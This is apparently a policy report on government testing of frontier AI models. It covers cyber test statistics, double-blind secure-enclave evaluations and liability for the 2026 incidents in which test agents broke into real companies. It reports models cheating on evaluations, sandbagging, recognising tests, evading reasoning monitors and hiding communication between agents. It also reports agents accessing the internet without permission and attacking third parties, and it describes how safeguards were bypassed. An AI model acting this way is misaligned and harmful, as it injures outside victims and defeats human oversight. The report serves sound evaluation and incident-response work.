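A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

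Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Test | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
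| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily. If both were equally good and nine successes fell at random among their combined 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did. That is better evidence of improvement, although it also rests on three successes.

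It is even harder to show that a model cannot do a task. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous, which is the conclusion officials most want.

A few successes show that the model can do the task, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 11%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is about 29%, and at a rate of 60% it is 94%.

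Evaluators could narrow the range by running the test more often. A hundred runs with 30 successes would give an interval of about 22% to 40%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, a hundred runs of Zero Energy would cost roughly $43,000, which a government can afford. Time is probably the greater difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, and the institute had four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra. To fit 12 runs into that period, it must have run several at once, and each parallel run needs its own copy of the network. Someone also has to check what the model did, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens.

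Shorter runs would be quicker but would understate what models can do, because models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens. For several older models, the institute compromised by doing 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only five of up to 100 million. It has since released a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise.

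The intervals describe how a model would do if it attacked the same simulated network again. They don't cover how its results might differ on another network, and more runs on the same one wouldn't remove that uncertainty. The institute had only two simulated networks when it tested Mythos Preview.

### What developers fixed

The best-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team learn how the system worked. In July 2025 the team looked for security flaws and found two that were previously unknown. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

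CAISI at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A conventional security team might have stopped at the software flaws, and an AI team might have missed them. OpenAI cites this as an example of government testers and a developer finding and fixing vulnerabilities together. It also says the collaborations strengthened protection against biological misuse.

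The CAISI team found these flaws partly by attacking the released product. Early access helped the team prepare, but a government that tested only before release might have missed the flaws.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that testers had bypassed its safeguards with fairly simple deceptions, including a false claim that a human had already reviewed the request, and that it had then fixed the weaknesses. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) retells the case and argues that people should judge CAISI by whether its work changes what companies release rather than by how many models it has evaluated.

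By that standard, the public evidence is encouraging but limited. The companies wrote both accounts and had reason to choose cases that ended well. Both accounts also concern faults in safeguards, which a developer can fix without making the model less capable. When a test shows that the model itself is dangerously capable, the developer can do little except restrict who uses it and for what.

OpenAI's own investigation concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", a threshold in the company's safety framework, and that it needed safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model. Zero Energy later supported that judgement.

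The range had a clearer effect on public advice. The NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also expected models with freely available weights to reach a similar level during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If he is right, OpenAI's restrictions give defenders some months to prepare, and they know from the test how urgent that work is.

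### Why a test can mislead

A simulated network can be easier or harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy had no security staff, real users or cloud services, and Haigh said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the network may also have been more secure than many real ones. The institute regards its results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them.

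A high score also does not translate directly into harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, relays an objection from sceptics that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. That may be because safeguards worked, attackers were slow to adapt, or the tests exaggerate the danger, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

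Models can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more skilled than it is, so evaluators have to read the record of a run before trusting its result. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The institute has compared ten methods for detecting it.

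The most troubling problem for tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain results for GPT-6 Astra, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the 29.2% figure. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it concludes that nobody real can be hurt.

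Hiding a test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 the institute reported an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

OpenAI reports related behaviour in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Evaluators can spot this only when the model writes this reasoning down. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

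Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real.

UK AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing a model's behaviour. Evaluators can recreate a known failure and see whether a new model repeats it. They have no comparable way to look for a failure that no model has yet shown, which the institute calls an urgent and open technical question. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

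## How can a test keep both sides' secrets?

To test a model, someone has to put it and the test questions on the same computer, and whoever controls that computer can normally copy both. A developer may lose its most valuable asset by handing over the model's weights, and an official who shares classified questions may be breaking the law.

Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak, because a model trained on them may remember the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) interprets earlier research on 31 models as strong evidence that about half had trained on leaked questions. It also cites a finding that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more. *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), from MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, reports that an independent rating of 26 benchmarks gave them a median of 5 out of 100 for longevity.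 MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. Its first version has 24,000 human-written questions, and MLCommons keeps further sets in reserve.

Governments have begun to write secret questions of their own. The company Scale AI and CAISSI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale's Max Fenkell says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the key was to use questions no model had seen. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on them. If any of those tests went through a developer's own servers, that developer has received the questions.

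### Testing through the developer's interface

The simplest arrangement is for the evaluator to send questions over the internet, as a customer would, and read the answers. The weights stay with the developer, who therefore needs little trust in the evaluator. This also suits tests that need tools, because the evaluator can connect the model to a simulated network that the evaluator controls.

The evaluator, however, has to trust the developer not to keep the questions, which arrive as readable text. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that contracts and rules against logging have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. Trask and colleagues worry more about accidents, such as an engineer who could spoil a benchmark by forgetting to exclude one log file from the next training run.

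The evaluator must also trust the developer to run the right model, since an answer doesn't prove which model produced it. Developers have some reason to be selective about what they show. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Sending evaluators to the developer

Some material is too sensitive to send out but can be shown to a few people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could examine it on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. These auditors can read internal records and interview staff, which customers cannot do. The developer has to trust only a few named people, and the weights stay on its premises.

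In summer 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded one of the most important questions, which was how the behaviour had arisen in training. A host could limit a test in the same way as this incident investigation.

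A visit does little to protect the evaluator's questions, because the visitors still have to type them into the developer's machines. It also takes up scarce specialists' time. Evaluators can get some of the benefit remotely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases. Anthropic thinks lasting collaboration helps outsiders find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

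### Moving the model to a government site

If the developer sends its weights to a government laboratory, officials can ask classified questions without showing them to the company, and can be sure that the model doesn't change between runs. But the developer has to trust the laboratory's guards, network and staff. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators receive weights for other high-stakes tests, but these are mostly evaluators close to the developer, such as its own employees.

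NIST opened a modest version of such a site in July 2026. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on sequestered data, which NIST keeps away from anyone who might train a model on it. Data owners submit a dataset and a task, and model owners submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data owner learns how well the leading models perform its task, and the model owner gets a comparison with competitors that none of them could have rigged by training on the questions.

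AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases but has set no dates.

The testbed deals well with contaminated scores, but it was not built to protect the most dangerous secrets. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive but unclassified material. That may be enough for a university, but probably not for a frontier developer worried about foreign intelligence services. Officials also could not submit classified questions.

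A government site that frontier developers would trust needs stronger protection than most of them have. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked three relevant projects among their ten most important. Confidential computing, which uses enclaves to protect weights and data while a model runs, came fourth. Joint investment by governments and developers in security that no company could achieve alone came sixth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights came eighth. A government could combine the three in one highly secure computing centre and offer developers space there. Developers would get protection against theft, and evaluators would have the models close by. This is still a proposal, and developers would have to accept running their models on government premises.

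Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection is a fairly cheap way to protect a model's weights at any site. Frontier weights take up far more space than the answers a test produces, so a slow connection makes the weights slow to steal without holding up an evaluator. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, while the same connection could carry about a million characters of answers every second.

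### What each level of access can settle

The right arrangement depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A model's answers alone can establish that it is able to do something dangerous, but they are poor evidence of why it behaved as it did or how it would behave in other situations.

Internal signals help with some of those questions. One is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text. If the model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a supposedly secret question, it may have seen that question in training. Evaluators can also examine activations, the numbers passing through the model as it works, for signs that it recognises a test. This evidence is indirect, but it can help where the model's answers alone aren't enough.

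Evaluators with the full weights can alter the model's activations and watch its behaviour change, or retrain it to remove its refusals. They can also repeat a run exactly. However, they have only the finished model.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that this can be too late. A model might start scheming against its developer partway through training and then learn to hide it before anyone outside runs a test. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have three further kinds of access:

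- Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, would show when a behaviour appeared.
- Training data, and records of the model's attempts at its training tasks, would show whether training had rewarded the behaviour.
- The developer's record of its decisions would show how staff had responded to warning signs.

Apollo has tried the first of these on a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint followed the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. But the run included no safety training, and Apollo had trained the checkpoints further for its experiment, so the result doesn't show that any released model behaves like this. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. Apollo's best practical argument is that evaluators could work while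 training continues, without delaying the release.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much an auditor has to take on trust, which is different from how deeply the auditor can look into the model. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

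An evaluator with a complete set of weights could still have a low level of assurance if the developer's word is the only evidence that the product customers use runs on those weights.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. It lets the developer and the evaluator use the same machine without either seeing the other's secret.

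The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt all the enclave's memory, so anyone who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

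Encryption is no help if the program inside is designed to send the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need proof of which program is running, and remote attestation provides it. The proof relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of computer files. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave. As the machine loads its software, each layer records the hash of the next before passing control to it.
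2. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a new public key. The signature shows that a genuine chip made the report, and the random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If they match, it uses the public key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
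4. The developer sends in its weights and the program that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the questions and the program that runs the test. They can practise beforehand with a mock model and invented questions.
5. Both sides review the programs and approve the run. The enclave will not start it with only one approval.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The temporary key disappears with it.

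The comparison in step 3 is only useful if people know which software each hash stands for. Ideally, every layer comes from public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file. If an evaluator lacks the skill to rebuild it, an outside expert can do so instead, and one honest expert getting a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

Step 5 is awkward because the programs may contain trade secrets too. The code that runs a model can reveal its design, and the grading code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but knows that it can't leak the questions.

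The cloud company that runs the machine and the manufacturer that made the chip could defeat the protection if they worked together, so the evaluator still has to trust them not to.

### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, has organised the main trials. The first, in 2024, involved staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, is the participants' account of it. In the second, in summer 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute headed by Miles Brundage, evaluated a Google model. Both trials used OpenMined's PySyft software.

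| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's private models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a private Google model |
| Questions | Five rows of the CAMEL-bio biology dataset | Unused AILuminate questions; in a separate run, Singapore's private questions |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 chip with AMD memory encryption, on Microsoft's cloud | One Nvidia H100 chip with Intel memory encryption, on Google's cloud |
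| Slowdown | Under 5%, a figure taken from other work | Under 5%, taken from Nvidia |
| Published result | A timing of the process | The method, but no safety score |

The first pilot was a rehearsal that involved no secrets. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 whose largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Loading the model and data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time explaining, checking and approving.

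The second pilot protected real secrets on both sides. AVERI's questions covered weapons, cyber attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, while Singapore's covered harmful content in its national context. According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

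Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the second pilot fell short of the ideal procedure in several ways. Google's engineers could not easily rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

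These gaps matter more because Google was both the company under test and the cloud provider. Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, and the design makes this claim much more credible than a contract alone would. But AVERI still had to trust Google's hidden code and its verification service. A government with classified questions would want to run the test on another company's cloud or its own machines, and to choose its own verifier. The 2024 design allowed for both.

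Neither pilot shows that the method works for the largest models. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the chip in the test had 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model fit in that memory at two bytes per weight, it had at most 40 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such chips just to hold it, and the chips would all have to exchange encrypted data. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next milestone.

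The American government has started work on the same method. On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party, with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research with PySyft on tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. The announcement gives aims but no results. Its example is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, which may be a sensible place to begin because a leak would do far less damage there than in a test about weapons.

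### How much does a score reveal?

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and every result reveals a little about the secrets inside. Information theory limits this leak to log₂ *N* bits for an output that can take *N* different values, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, each marked pass or fail, and the developer receives only the total. The total has 501 possible values, from 0 to 500, so it gives the developer at most log₂ 501, or about 9, bits of information. If the developer receives the result for each question, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the limit is 500 bits.

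| Output released | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole test | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10% | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Total score | 501 | 9 bits |
| Result for every question | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 bits |

The total usually reveals less than the maximum, because some scores are much more likely than others. If the model had an even chance of answering each question correctly, its score would nearly always fall between 220 and 280, and the total would reveal about 5.5 bits on average.

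Repeated tests reveal more information. At 9 bits per run, 56 runs could in principle reveal as much as one full list of results. A developer might submit slightly different versions of a model and compare the total scores. If extra training in chemistry raised the score from 310 to 340, the developer could guess that at least 30 questions involved chemistry. The parties should therefore agree on the number of runs as well as the form of the output.

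These bits describe the results, not the wording of the questions, so a developer who learns that its model failed question 212 still doesn't know what the question was. The model's written answers are far more revealing, because an answer usually repeats the subject of the question. If each of the 500 answers has 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, together they can carry about 1.7 million bits. It was therefore important that the 2026 pilot hid the answers as well as the questions from Google, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports.

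The developer can take reassurance from the same arithmetic. A dishonest evaluator might write a test program that outputs the weights disguised as answers. But 40 billion weights at 16 bits each come to 640 billion bits, so extracting them all would take nearly 400,000 tests of that size. A more realistic worry is that a competitor could learn from the answers themselves. Apollo acknowledges that releasing a model's written reasoning in bulk carries this sort of risk.

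### Where enclaves fall short

The calculation covers only the output that both sides agreed to, and an enclave with a hardware flaw may leak in other ways. Trask and colleagues list several kinds of attack that have worked on secure hardware, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing, and fault injection, which disturbs the chip so that it makes mistakes the attacker can use. They argue that finding such flaws has made enclaves for ordinary processors more mature, but enclaves for AI chips were still in public testing when they wrote. Large clusters add a new risk, since the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

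Attestation lets an evaluator refuse a machine whose built-in software is too old, which helps against known flaws but not against one that only the attacker knows about. Weights and classified questions stay valuable for years, so a single undiscovered flaw could be very damaging. For the most sensitive tests, it is better to use an enclave inside a guarded building than instead of one.

Secrecy also makes results harder to explain. If the enclave releases only a total score, nobody can read the record of the run to check whether the model cheated. The evaluator can avoid this by arranging to receive the full answers, as AVERI did, but the developer must still rely on the evaluator's account of what went wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit, which is difficult for a company that can't see the questions. The evaluator could reveal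 a few disputed questions and then stop using them, though this would be a much greater loss for a test with a dozen classified questions than for one with thousands in reserve.

This method works worst for tests that need tools or the internet. An enclave keeps secrets by stopping its software from sending messages out, but a model attacking a simulated company has to send commands to other machines. Evaluators could put the simulated network inside the enclave too, but both sides would have much more software to inspect before approving the run. With open internet access, the model could reveal a secret question by typing it into a search engine. Agents have also escaped from supposedly closed tests. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

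Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation might one day help with containment as well. If a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. The machine would have to keep checking during the run, because the procedure they describe hashes the software only as it loads. Attestation also wouldn't stop a model that misused the tools it had been given without altering the software.

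## Who is responsible when a test harms outsiders?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such disclosures did not yet establish an industry pattern. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half of these reached an outside party. The count comes from an opinion article in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

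### Who ran the tests and who noticed

OpenAI ran its test internally to measure how well several models could attack software. From 11 July, the models moved through Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used four accounts on other services.

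Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

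OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or OpenAI's response after its own alert.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had attacked real organisations in six of them. Irregular, a security testing company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

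In the case Anthropic considered most serious, a model got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's network. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations it had identified. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

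In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The planned outside review was therefore useful even before METR started work.

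Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

The UK government was responsible for one of the summer's tests, in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and switched off its cyber safeguards. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs and reported the incident on 4 August. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm, though the institute was assessing its own test.

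### The pause in outside testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. Internal tests soon restarted, but for several weeks outside organisations could not run cyber tests on its unreleased models. On 31 August the company said these tests had resumed, Reuters reported. Anthropic did not say whether government institutes had to stop too, but its announcement included no exception for them.

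Before external testing could resume, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new duties, listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before each evaluation, testers should check that the environment is sealed, tell the model which targets are off limits, and make sure the task can be solved. They should also monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

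The request, read literally, also covers government institutes that test such models. A company can reasonably set conditions when it hands over an unusually dangerous version of its product. But developers can already refuse access, and these conditions would also give them a say in how officials carry out their tests.

A mistake involving one contractor interrupted independent cyber testing of a leading developer's unreleased models. Governments that rely on voluntary access therefore have a stake in how safely private evaluators work, even when no official is involved in the test.

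### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models, as ExecutiveGov reports.

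Incidents in which an AI system is the attacker needed a new definition, because in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a "control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to keep the agent within its task or under human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

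An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The event is then not primarily a control incident, even though the victim may suffer the same damage as from an uninstructed action.

Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because its staff had told the models to attack something without saying which systems were off limits. The cases probably still qualify, since implicit limits count and nobody meant the models to attack real companies. The incident OpenAI's team saw in May was at least a near miss.

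The agencies group the ten practices into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Limit what agents can reach, rehearse the response to an incident, bring in independent auditors, and assess the risk before a run.
- **Detect.** Define what each agent may do, watch for departures from it, and keep agents away from the monitoring systems.
- **Respond.** Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents, and preserve the evidence needed for an investigation.
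- **Recover.** Check that the controls work before letting agents resume.
- **Report.** Tell the organisations affected, meet any legal duty to report, and share information with the government and the public.

An organisation should start or resume a run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before restarting, it should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should also record its decision and the risk it has accepted. No official outside the organisation has to approve.

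Such a rule might have helped OpenAI in July, when agents got back online soon after the repairs. But leaders can judge only the risks they know about, and OpenAI's leaders did not know what colleagues had seen in May. The rule is also harder to apply when two organisations share a test. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was open to the internet. If each company's leaders had approved the run assuming the other company had checked, the result would have been the same. Anthropic's new terms deal with this problem better because they tell the outside tester what to check.

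The last three practices cover reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should also report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should tell the public "as early as feasible", which sets no deadline. All of this is voluntary, like the White House accord that followed the summer's incidents.

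### Who would have to pay?

The law on accidents like these is unsettled. Prosecutors would struggle to use the main computer crime laws. The American offence requires intentional access without authorisation, and the British one requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Staff who believed that a test was sealed would lack that intent or knowledge, and a court cannot convict a model. The Australian government is nevertheless considering whether one of OpenAI's incidents broke Australian law.

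A victim would more likely sue for negligence. It would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The last point may be hard to prove, because British and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, which includes much of what a break-in costs a company, such as staff time and lost business.

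The October practices may make it easier to show that a developer lacked care. The lawyers who summarised them in the National Law Review, one of whom contributes to NIST's AI consortium, expect courts and others to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A developer that ignored the practices would also struggle to argue, after the summer of 2026, that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

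OpenAI's case is the simplest, since one company owned the models, ran the test and missed the warnings. In Anthropic's cases, responsibility depends on why the models attacked. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On that account, both Anthropic and Irregular are to blame, because they set up and checked the test.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. In some experiments, its staff replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Irregular had no control over how Anthropic trained its models, so this account shifts some of the responsibility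 back to Anthropic. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A court could find both companies at fault. Suppose a victim loses $1 million and the court divides the blame equally. Where the law makes them jointly liable, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which then has to recover $500,000 from the other. The companies can agree on a different division in their contract, but the contract cannot remove the victim's claim because the victim never signed it.

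Contracts often leave unclear who is responsible when a test harms outsiders. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and wanted clear responsibilities across vendors, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Government testing has the same need. The terms NIST has made public for its testing agreements cover access, research and information sharing, but not damage to outsiders.

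If a public institute caused the accident, the claim would be against the government. American law lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but exempts many decisions that involve policy judgement. Officials might argue that giving a model internet access for a realistic test was such a decision. UK AISI's incident probably won't settle the question in Britain, since nobody can claim compensation without a loss.

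### Would voluntary reporting have been faster?

A developer can report only what it has noticed. In most of these cases, noticing took much longer than telling the victim.

| Case | From the break-in until the developer knew | From then until it notified the victim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | about 3 months | at least 3 days |
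| Anthropic, fourth case | about 7 months | no date given |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days |

A promise to report promptly would have made little difference to the first two cases, though it might have helped indirectly if it had covered near misses. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI went public. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in May, Anthropic and other developers might have started looking in June. But if the report had gone only to CAISSI and the NSA, officials would have had to pass the warning on to them.

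NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. The search that OpenAI's announcement prompted at Anthropic is good evidence that sharing is valuable.

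Developers also have reasons to stay quiet, since a report can bring lawsuits, lost contracts and bad publicity. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to keep the findings legally protected. This is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it conflicts with the agencies' wish that developers share transcripts with victims.

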